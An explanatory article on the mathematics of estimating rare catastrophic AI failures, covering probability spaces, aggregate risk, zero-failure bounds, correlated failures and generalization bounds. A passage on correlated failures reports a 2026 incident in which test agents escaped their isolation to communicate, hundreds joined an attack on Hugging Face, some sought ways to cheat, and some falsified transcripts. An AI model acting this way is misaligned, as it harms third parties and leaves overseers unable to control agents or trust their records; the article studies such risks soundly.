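# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic AI failures: the mathematical foundations

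## What does it mean to assign a probability to an AI failure?

An AI system fails catastrophically when its behaviour causes very large or irreversible harm. Developers test their systems before release, partly to learn how likely such failures are, but the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. According to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an evaluation of such a model typically uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million queries will very probably not appear in a thousand test queries, but it will occur about a hundred times a day in a model that processes a billion queries daily.

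Statisticians, insurers and reliability engineers have long had to estimate the chance of events they have never observed, and many of the methods now used for AI come from their work. These methods share the language of measure-theoretic probability, which makes it possible to tell whether two people who quote different figures for the risk from an AI system have different events in mind.

### A probability space for a deployed assistant

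The standard definitions come from Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950, first published in German in 1933). They start from a set of possible outcomes and a collection of its subsets, called events. Every event has a probability, a number that is zero or more, and the set of all outcomes has probability 1. If two events have no outcome in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The set of outcomes, the collection of events and the rule that assigns the probabilities, called the measure, make up a probability space. For two tosses of a coin, for example, the outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses agree" is the set that contains HH and TT.

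Suppose a company puts a chat assistant online. An outcome here is a whole history of the queries users send, the outputs the model samples in reply, and whatever follows from those outputs in the world. Each part involves chance, because users differ in what they ask, the model can answer the same query differently on different occasions, and a dangerous answer may or may not reach someone who acts on it. A failure is a set of such histories, for example all those in which the assistant gives working instructions for making chlorine gas at least once. The failure occurs if the actual history belongs to this set.

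In practice, nobody writes out that set. Testers instead use a judge, which is a rule, classifier or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Jones and colleagues represent the judge as a function B that equals 1 for an output with the behaviour being tested and 0 for any other output. One of their checks for chlorine gas looks for the word "bleach" anywhere in the output. This check is quick and easy to repeat, but it also flags a warning never to mix bleach with acids, and it misses a recipe that uses the chemical name instead. Different judges pick out different sets of histories, which in general have different probabilities.

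### Why some sets of histories have no probability

With finitely many outcomes, one can give each outcome a probability and add them up. Histories do not allow this, because they have no maximum length. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an endless series of fair coin tosses. Each infinite sequence has probability ½ × ½ × ½ × …, which is zero, so adding up the probabilities of the individual sequences would give 0. But the set of all sequences must have probability 1, because some sequence must come up.

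There are uncountably many sequences, which means that no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can include them all. This resolves the problem, because the rule for adding probabilities applies only to lists. But as Du and colleagues explain, under standard assumptions of set theory no measure can give each individual sequence probability zero and still give a probability to every set of sequences. Mathematicians therefore assign probabilities only to a smaller collection of sets, called measurable sets. This collection contains the complement of each of its sets and the union of any list of them.

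A failure must be measurable to have a probability, which is a mild condition for the assistant. Any failure that a judge can recognise from the first thousand outputs is measurable, and so is anything built from such failures with countably many uses of "and", "or" and "not". For example, "the assistant fails at some point" is the union of "it fails at query 1", "it fails at query 2" and so on, so it is measurable even though no finite record could rule it out.

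### Building the measure one step at a time

Given the text so far, a language model assigns probabilities only to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a longer piece of text. For example, if three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the three together have probability 0.01. These products give the probability of every set of the form "all sequences that begin like this". A classical theorem of Carathéodory then extends the probabilities, in exactly one way, to all the measurable sets that can be built from these. Du and colleagues construct the measure of a language model along these lines. They also prove that for a Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, an endless output has probability zero, even though there is no maximum length.

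The history of a deployment includes many replies, as well as users and consequences. Two theorems guarantee that a probability measure on such histories exists. The first, Kolmogorov's extension theorem, starts with the joint distribution of every finite group of steps. These distributions must be consistent. For example, ignoring step 3 in the distribution for steps 1 to 3 must give the distribution for steps 1 and 2. If they are consistent, exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences matches them all.

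The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem needs less to start from. It uses kernels, which are rules that take the history so far and return a probability distribution for the next item. From a starting point, the first kernel gives a distribution for the next item. We draw an item from it, feed the longer history to the second kernel, draw again, and so on. The theorem states that continuing this procedure forever determines exactly one probability measure on infinite trajectories, whatever kind of object the items are. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof, along with an informal description.

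This fits the assistant well because a user's next question often depends on the assistant's last answer. One kernel can describe the user's next message, another the model's reply, and a third what people do with that reply. The construction is familiar for programs that act and observe in turn. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, a set of online notes, uses the theorem to define a measure on the infinite record of an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option and receives a random reward. When the kernels are all the same and do not depend on the history, the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Most of the simple formulas for testing assume this special case.

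### Infinitely many events, and probability zero

The rule for adding the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events extends to any finite number of them. To extend it to an infinite list, Kolmogorov needed one more axiom. It says that if each event in an infinite sequence is contained in the one before, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities must tend to zero. Given the other axioms, this is equivalent to countable additivity, which says that for any finite or infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Kolmogorov wrote that observation yields only finite probability spaces, and that he adopted the restriction "arbitrarily" because it had proved expedient.

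Countable additivity lets us approximate the probability that an assistant ever fails using finite calculations. Let the n-th event be "the first failure comes at query n". These events are mutually exclusive, so the probability that the assistant ever fails is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity also rules out unusable assignments in which each of these events has probability zero but the probability of ever failing is 1, so that failure is certain even though every finite period of operation carries no risk.

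An event with probability zero can still happen. Whatever infinite sequence of coin tosses comes up, it had probability zero beforehand. Kolmogorov notes that such an event may occur in a long series of trials, and that we can expect only that it will make up a very small fraction of them.

For language models the more common mistake runs the other way. The usual last step of the network, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, and an exponential is always positive. In exact arithmetic, then, every token has some chance at every step, and every finite text has some chance of following any query, however harmful the text. It is not very informative to ask whether such a model can produce a dangerous answer. The useful question is how often. (Developers can change this by sampling only from the likeliest tokens, which gives some texts a probability of exactly zero.)

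### When two distributions differ

Testers rarely sample queries in the proportions in which users will send them. The tool for moving between two distributions is the density ratio, which states how many times more likely an outcome is under one distribution than under the other. Mathematicians call it the Radon-Nikodym derivative. If Q is the distribution in testing, P the distribution in deployment and r the density ratio of P to Q, then the deployment probability of an event A is the integral of r over A with respect to Q:

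P(A) = ∫_A r dQ

In plainer terms, one counts each failure in testing with weight r.

Suppose that 10% of test queries and 1% of deployment queries concern chemistry, and that the model fails on 1 in 10,000 chemistry queries and 1 in 10 million other queries. The density ratio is 0.1 for chemistry queries and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for the rest. The failure rate in testing is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. Weighting the chemistry and non-chemistry contributions to that rate by 0.1 and 1.1 gives a deployment failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a ninth of the test rate.

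The calculation requires P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that any event with probability zero in testing also has probability zero in deployment. This condition fails if the tests contain no Swahili queries but some users write in Swahili. Reweighting the test results cannot account for failures that the tests could not produce. The condition also fails if testers sample only the most likely tokens but the deployed model samples from all of them.

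### From one query to a deployment

The query risk is the probability that the model fails on a given query. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many outputs for the same query and calculating the share that the judge marks as failures. They find that many queries the model nearly always refuses still have a small but nonzero query risk.

A deployment consists of many queries. Say there are n of them, with query risks p₁ to pₙ, and the model samples one output for each, independently. Query i passes without failure with probability 1 − pᵢ, and independence allows one to multiply. The aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure over the whole deployment, is therefore

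1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and if every query has the same risk p this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The second formula also holds for i.i.d. queries that have not yet arrived, with p as the average query risk over their distribution.

Take p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10⁶. It is tempting to think that a one-in-a-million failure is then certain, or else that it is still unlikely. In fact (1 − 10⁻⁶) to the power 10⁶ is very close to 1/e, or 0.368, so the aggregate risk is about 63%. For other sizes of deployment, with the same query risk:

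| Queries | Expected number of failures | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When np is small, the aggregate risk is approximately np. Keeping the aggregate risk of a million queries down to 1% therefore requires a query risk of about 10⁻⁸. For a billion queries a day over a year, the same 1% limit requires a query risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Kolmogorov observed more generally that even if each of a very large number of statements is practically certain, they may not all be true.

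The aggregate risk also depends on how risk is distributed across queries. If one query in a million has a query risk of one half and the rest have none, the aggregate risk is 50%. If every query instead has a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the query risks have the same sum, but the aggregate risk is 39%. Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the largest query risks, so an average may not show which queries are dangerous.

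All of this assumes that failures are independent. If they are not, the product formula no longer holds in general, but the aggregate risk still cannot exceed the sum of the query risks.

### Risk with no end date

Suppose that, instead of answering a finite number of queries, the assistant and its successors run indefinitely, with some probability of a failure each year. If that probability stays at 1% and the years are independent, the chance of no failure is 37% after a century and about 0.7% after five centuries. This chance tends to zero, so failure is certain in the long run. If the risk starts at 1% but halves every year, the yearly risks add up to only 2%, and the chance that a failure ever occurs is just under 2%.

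The general rule comes from the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur, whether or not they are independent. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many occur. Du and colleagues use the lemmas to show that if the events are independent and each has a probability below 1, the chance that none of them occurs is zero exactly when the sum is infinite.

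A risk that falls towards zero may therefore still not fall fast enough to leave any chance that the failure never happens. Du and colleagues work through two cases in which the event is the end of a text, and the arithmetic is the same for a failure. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of getting through T periods without the event is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero as T grows. If the risk in period t is 1/(eᵗ + 1), counting from t = 0, the first risk is again 1/2, but later risks fall exponentially and have a finite sum. The event then has about a 30% chance of never happening.

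A constant yearly risk of catastrophe, however small, makes catastrophe inevitable if the years are independent, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant has a flaw which causes a failure every year, and a 99% chance that it has no flaw and never fails. The risk in any given year is 1%, so the sum over all years is infinite, yet the chance that a failure ever occurs is only 1%. Whether failure is certain depends on the risk in each year given that no failure has occurred before it. If these conditional risks have an infinite sum, failure is certain even without independence, by another lemma of Du and colleagues. In the example, the conditional risk is 1% in the first year and zero from then on.

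### One output, one deployment, one society

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three different events: a single output is harmful, a deployment contains at least one harmful output, and society suffers a catastrophe. Suppose the query risk, the probability that a given output is harmful, is 10⁻⁶. Over a million queries, the probability of at least one harmful output is 63%. If one harmful output in a billion goes on to cause a catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe from this deployment is about 10⁻⁹.

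For some behaviours, a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case the last two events nearly coincide. But a catastrophe may also happen without any output that the judge would mark. For example, an assistant might help with a hundred steps of a harmful project, each of which looks innocent by itself. The aggregate risk under a given judge is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

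The events also differ in whether they can be repeated. To apply his theory to experiments, Kolmogorov assumed conditions that can be repeated any number of times, so that the share of trials in which an event occurs will come close to its probability. Researchers can send the same query to a model a million times, but they cannot rerun a society, and people disagree about what a probability means in that case.

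### What the axioms leave open

Kolmogorov calls his axioms consistent but not complete, because different problems require different probability spaces. A measure under which the assistant never fails satisfies every axiom, and so does one under which it fails at the first query. The extension theorems construct a measure on histories from one-step probabilities, but someone has to supply those probabilities, so the theorems don't determine which measure to use.

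The developer can compute these probabilities from the network for the model's own outputs, but no such formula exists for users. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a beta test can partly correct for a difference between the two, but not for changes over time. It is even harder to assign a probability to the consequences of a harmful output, because they depend on what people do with it. Treating events as independent is also a claim about the world. Kolmogorov considered the question of when real events may be treated this way one of the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences, and he left it outside his book.

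We must also define failure before we can apply the axioms. A company that identifies failures with a panel of chemists instead of a keyword search will get a different probability from the same model and queries. Both probabilities can be correct, and no theorem of probability determines which one a regulator should ask for.

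## What does a run of tests without a failure prove?

Suppose a company has chosen a judge, tests its model on 10,000 queries drawn at random from those its users will send, and finds no failures. The tests could easily have missed very rare failures, but a model that fails on one query in a hundred would have had almost no chance of passing them all. A clean run is therefore evidence against high failure rates, and a short calculation shows how high a rate must be for the run to count against it.

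### The rule of three

If every test fails with the same probability p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate above which a clean run would occur less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

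After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that processes a billion queries a day fails 300,000 times a day. A million clean tests would lower the bound to 3,000 failures a day, and a billion would lower it to three.

Keeping the aggregate risk of N queries to 1% requires a query risk of at most about 0.01/N. Setting 3/n equal to 0.01/N gives n = 300N, so testers need about 300 tests without a failure for every query in the deployment.

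If some tests fail, the same reasoning still works. The upper bound after k failures is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time, which means solving

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. In 10,000 tests, one failure gives a bound of 4.7 in 10,000 and ten failures give about 17 in 10,000. To get a lower limit as well, one allows 2.5% for each end instead of 5% for one. The result is the Clopper-Pearson interval, named after the statisticians who described it in 1934. One failure in 10,000 tests gives an interval from 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. With no failures, the interval runs from zero to 3.7 in 10,000, slightly higher than the rule of three because of the split.

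The interval has a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that it contains the true failure rate with at least the stated confidence for the number of tests actually run, whatever that rate is. The more familiar method of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors fails badly here, because after a run without failures it gives an interval from zero to zero.

### What "95% confidence" asserts

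The 95% describes the procedure that produces the bound, not the probability that this model's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report on self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, explain that the bound is random before the tests because it depends on their results. Once the results are in, the bound is fixed, and the true rate either lies below it or does not.

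Suppose testers run 3,000 queries on each of 1,000 models, and every model fails on average once in 1,000 queries. About 50 models get through without a failure. The testers' upper bound on the failure rate of these models is 0.998 in 1,000, just below the true rate. The other 950 or so fail at least once and receive bounds of about 1.6 in 1,000 or more, which are correct. The bounds are therefore correct for about 95% of the models but wrong for every model that passed. If the company releases only models that passed, every model it releases has a higher failure rate than its bound allows.

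Repeating the test until the model passes has a similar effect. If a company gives one of these models fresh batches of 3,000 queries until a batch produces no failures, it has a slightly better than even chance of getting such a batch within 14 tries. The bound is valid only if testers decide on the number of tests in advance and count every batch.

A probability about one particular model requires a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the tests. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) prefer to work with a prior. They call the usual reading of confidence "rather contrived" because it refers to experiments that nobody has performed. They also say that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong.

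### A hundred thousand years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this corresponds to a chance of about 10% that at least one such failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

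Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a slightly stricter case, a system whose probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They doubt that anyone could afford more than about ten copies.

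Kalra and Paddock apply the zero-failure formula to cars. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Less severe events take fewer miles to test for. Showing with the same confidence that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

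The 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. To have a 90% chance, they would need a fatality rate about 28 times lower than the one the test is meant to demonstrate. If deaths occur, the testers must estimate a rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

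### Faster tests and evidence from design

Butler and Finelli find that running tests faster than real life works for systems that receive few inputs. If testing an input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing to reach their target, but one that receives a single input a day needs only 1.3 years. A flight control system receives inputs quickly, and its designers cannot slow it down. A language model that answers a billion queries a day also receives inputs very quickly. Its developer can test many copies in parallel, but running 300 times the deployment's queries will still take about 300 times as much computing.

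In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their paper and agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the limit by then came from other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the judge are completely trustworthy. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

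Another reply is that testers always know something about how a system was built. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, makes this point against Kalra and Paddock. It argues that manufacturers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the realistic question is how much test driving adds to the confidence they already have. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on this earlier confidence.

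Evidence from a system's design is hard to turn into a failure probability as small as 10⁻⁹. By the zero-failure formula, a development method that has produced ten safe systems out of ten could still produce an unsafe one 26% of the time. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, sensibly recommend building systems so that others can analyse them, for example by keeping the number of interacting components low, but this is also hard to express as such a small number. Littlewood and Strigini consider mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. A proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

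### Several versions and a vote

Redundancy looks more promising because it could turn moderate reliability into very high reliability, but the gain depends on how often the redundant programs fail together. Several teams separately write versions of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, the system fails within an hour with probability of about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

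*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, thoroughly tested program.

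Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than independent versions would, and on some inputs eight versions failed at once. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007. If failures were independent, the chance of eight versions failing on the same input at least once in a million tests would be at most about 1 in 10¹³.

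This can happen even if the students didn't copy from each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because both have a 10% chance of failing on every hard input.

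Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it and stressed that it had tested one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. It did not show that redundancy is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version. The size of the gain is hard to determine. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and joint failures occur once in 10⁷ hours, about a thousand times more often than independence implies. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure.

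The same question arises for programs written by language models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers with the same training background or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. Language models trained on much the same text might do the same. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) observes that earlier studies of such programs looked mainly at correctness, diversity and code quality, which do not show whether separately generated versions fail independently. A developer who uses one language model to check another and multiplies their failure rates is also assuming that the two fail independently, which may not be true.

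### Which queries, and how many really different ones

The rule of three assumes that testers draw queries from the distribution that the model will face. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) made a similar point about the RAND figures, noting that test miles count only if they cover the same range and frequency of conditions as the human driving used for comparison. A million miles on dry motorways gives little evidence about safety on icy streets. Drawing conclusions when the distributions differ is a separate problem.

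The tests must also be independent. Suppose a company's 10,000 test queries consist of 100 topics, each phrased in 100 ways, and the model either fails on every phrasing of a topic or on none. The company has then effectively run only 100 independent tests, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. In practice the correct bound will be somewhere between these figures, and the number of queries alone is not enough to determine it.

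### A repaired model is a new model

The bound applies only to the system that was tested. Suppose a developer finds one failure in 10,000 tests, retrains the model to remove it and reruns the same queries, this time without a failure. The rule of three does not apply to the second run, because the developer has adjusted the model to pass those particular queries. A valid bound for the retrained model requires a fresh sample of queries, and the earlier tests do not count towards it.

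A repaired model may be worse than it was before. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Only another long run without failures can give confidence that the repair did no harm. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point at which a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

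Even perfect repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testers found and fixed faults. The total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure at the first estimate and 70 times at the second. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet their aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

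### Errors by the judge

Judges make errors of two kinds. Say that a judge catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable outputs. The share of outputs it flags is then

sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one acceptable output in 1,000. A million tests will produce about one true flag and 1,000 false ones. Subtracting the expected 1,000 does not help, because the number of false flags typically varies by about 32 from one batch to the next. Even testers who knew the false-flag rate exactly would need about four billion tests before the number of true failures reached twice this random variation. Having people check the flagged outputs is usually better, though in this example they would have to read about 1,000 outputs to find one failure.

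A run with no flags limits the combined rate of true and false flags, so false flags don't undermine it. Missed failures are more dangerous, because if the judge catches only a fraction s of failures, a clean run limits sp rather than p, and the bound on p is about 3/(ns). If the judge catches one failure in five, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 15 in 10,000. To measure s, testers need a representative collection of failures, which they don't have when failures are too rare to observe. If the judge always misses some type of failure, no number of clean tests puts a limit on the rate of that type.

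### When many systems fail together

Agents are programs in which a language model takes actions by itself. A company may run thousands of them at once, and the danger may come from many failing together. If 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given week, the expected number of failures is one, whether or not they fail independently. But the probability of no failures, and the probability of many, depend on what the agents share.

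In the middle row of the table below, a shared condition, such as a faulty update, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and under it each agent fails with probability one half. Without that condition, each agent fails independently about once in 2,000 weeks. In the last row, either all the agents fail or none do.

| Cause of failures | Chance that any agent fails | Average number of failures, if any | Chance that 100 or more fail |
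|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| Partly shared | 39% | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| Fully shared | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

When agents' failures share a cause, it is less likely that any agent fails but far more likely that many fail at once. If a catastrophe requires 100 agents to fail together, assuming their failures are independent makes a 1 in 1,000 risk look impossible. Testing all 1,000 agents in the same ordinary week would not reveal this risk, because if the cause is fully shared, the 1,000 tests amount to one.

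An incident in July 2026 shows that failures on this scale can happen. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had several things in common. Many of those that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They also used the same internal software service, through which they noticed each other. If each of the 1,200 had instead joined independently with a probability of 1%, the expected number of attackers would have been 12, and the chance of 700 would have been less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

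The 1,200 were not a random sample of the agents, and one incident is little evidence of how often such conditions arise, so the 58% figure does not estimate an agent's chance of joining an attack. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents that misbehave may also be the ones that alter the evidence, which makes the transcripts harder for judges to rely on.

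The agents' failures had shared causes, but failing agents also recruited others. If each failing agent recruits m others on average, and m is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) failures, counting the first. This average is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. When m is above 1, the failure can spread until few agents are left to recruit. Tests of isolated agents cannot measure m, because those agents have no others to recruit.

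## Do test guarantees hold when there are infinitely many hypotheses?

If the weights of a neural network can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many possible networks. For any finite set of tests, some of these networks would pass every test and fail on every other query. It may therefore seem that a finite number of tests can't guarantee anything.

The zero-failure bound holds however many networks are possible, as long as the company fixed its network before drawing the test queries. If the company used the test results to choose the network, the bound needs a correction that depends on the size of the hypothesis space, the set of models the company could have chosen.

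### A model fixed before the tests

Suppose a company finishes its model and then draws 3,000 test queries at random. As before, the chance that all 3,000 pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which depends only on this model's failure rate p. If they all pass, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 in 1,000, whether the company could have built ten models or infinitely many. There is a network that passes exactly these queries and fails on the rest, but the company could have built it only by guessing the queries in advance.

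Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, gives a more general bound for a single fixed hypothesis. It covers any score between 0 and 1, though not harm without an upper limit. With confidence 1 − δ,

true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 3,000 tests without a failure, the general formula gives a bound of 2.2%, about 22 times the zero-failure bound. The formula is loose when failures are rare, so the exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes is better.

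### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose the company trains 1,000 candidates, runs them all on the same 3,000 queries and releases one that never failed. As in the earlier example of 1,000 models, the simple bound of 1 in 1,000 may be wrong for every candidate that passes. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving many archers one shot each and picking the one with the best shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably make a good shot by luck.

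The correction uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. A candidate with a failure rate above b passes n tests with a probability below (1 − b)ⁿ. With M candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad passes is therefore below M(1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for b gives

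b = 1 − (0.05/M)^(1/n), or about ln(20M)/n

For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bounds are:

| Candidates | 95% upper bound on the failure rate of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 5.6 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 7.9 in 1,000 |

The bound depends on the number of candidates, M, only through its logarithm, so even a billion candidates make it only about eight times higher than a single candidate would. But M must count every candidate the company could have chosen, not just those it tried. When engineers adjust a model by hand in response to test results, nobody has a list of the models they might have ended up with.

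There are finitely many prompts of a given length. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that their number is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length, which can make such bounds useless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. If a company picks one that passes all 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7.5%. With 100 tests, the bound is about 90%.

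### A fresh test set

The company can instead choose a candidate on one batch of 3,000 queries and then test only that candidate on a second batch of the same size. The second batch played no part in the choice, so if it produces no failures, the bound is again 1 in 1,000. This takes about 3 million test runs in all. To get the same bound from a single batch, the company would have to run all 1,000 candidates on about 9,900 queries each, or 9.9 million runs.

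Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should switch to reporting results with the test set bound, an exact calculation for a classifier chosen without using the test data. If the chosen candidate fails, its replacement must be tested on another fresh batch of test data, just as a repaired model must be.

### An endless list of candidates

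The union bound divides the 5% chance of error equally among the candidates. With infinitely many candidates, an equal share would be zero. The Occam bound divides it unequally instead. Before the tests, the company gives each candidate h a weight π(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. It then allows candidate h a chance of error of π(h) × 5%. Because probability is countably additive, the union bound also works for an infinite list, and the total chance of error is at most 5%. After n tests without a failure, the bound for candidate h is about

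ln(20/π(h)) / n

Seldin suggests giving candidate number i a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to exactly 1. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1.2 in 1,000 for the first candidate, 5.6 in 1,000 for the thousandth and 10.2 in 1,000 for the millionth. The company can look at all the results before choosing any candidate on the infinite list, and its bound is still valid.

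Weights can also depend on the length of each candidate's description. If no description is the beginning of another, a candidate that takes k bits to describe can have weight 2⁻ᵏ. With 3,000 tests, each extra bit then raises the bound by about 0.23 in 1,000. The name Occam refers to this preference for short descriptions, but the bound does not assume that simple models are safer. Seldin stresses that the weights are only a device for deriving the bound. Unlike a Bayesian prior, they do not have to express anyone's beliefs. A poor choice of weights makes the bounds looser but not invalid, as long as the company fixes the weights before seeing the results.

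### Uncountably many candidates

When there are uncountably many candidates, no list can include them all, and at most countably many can have positive weights. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found another approach, based on the fact that a finite set of tests cannot distinguish most of these candidates from each other.

Suppose a filter blocks every query whose danger score is above some threshold. The threshold can be any real number, so there are uncountably many such filters. But if 100 test queries all have different scores, the filters can divide them in only 101 ways, because the number of scores above the threshold, from 0 to 100, determines which queries are blocked.

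A hypothesis space shatters a set of queries if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some hypothesis produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the space shatters. The threshold filters have VC dimension 1 because they can block or allow any single query, but cannot block the lower-scoring of two queries while allowing the higher-scoring one. Rules that add up d weighted features and compare the total with a threshold have VC dimension d + 1.

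By Sauer's lemma, a space with VC dimension d can label n queries in at most nᵈ + 1 ways. With d = 3 and n = 100, that is about a million of the 10³⁰ conceivable ways.

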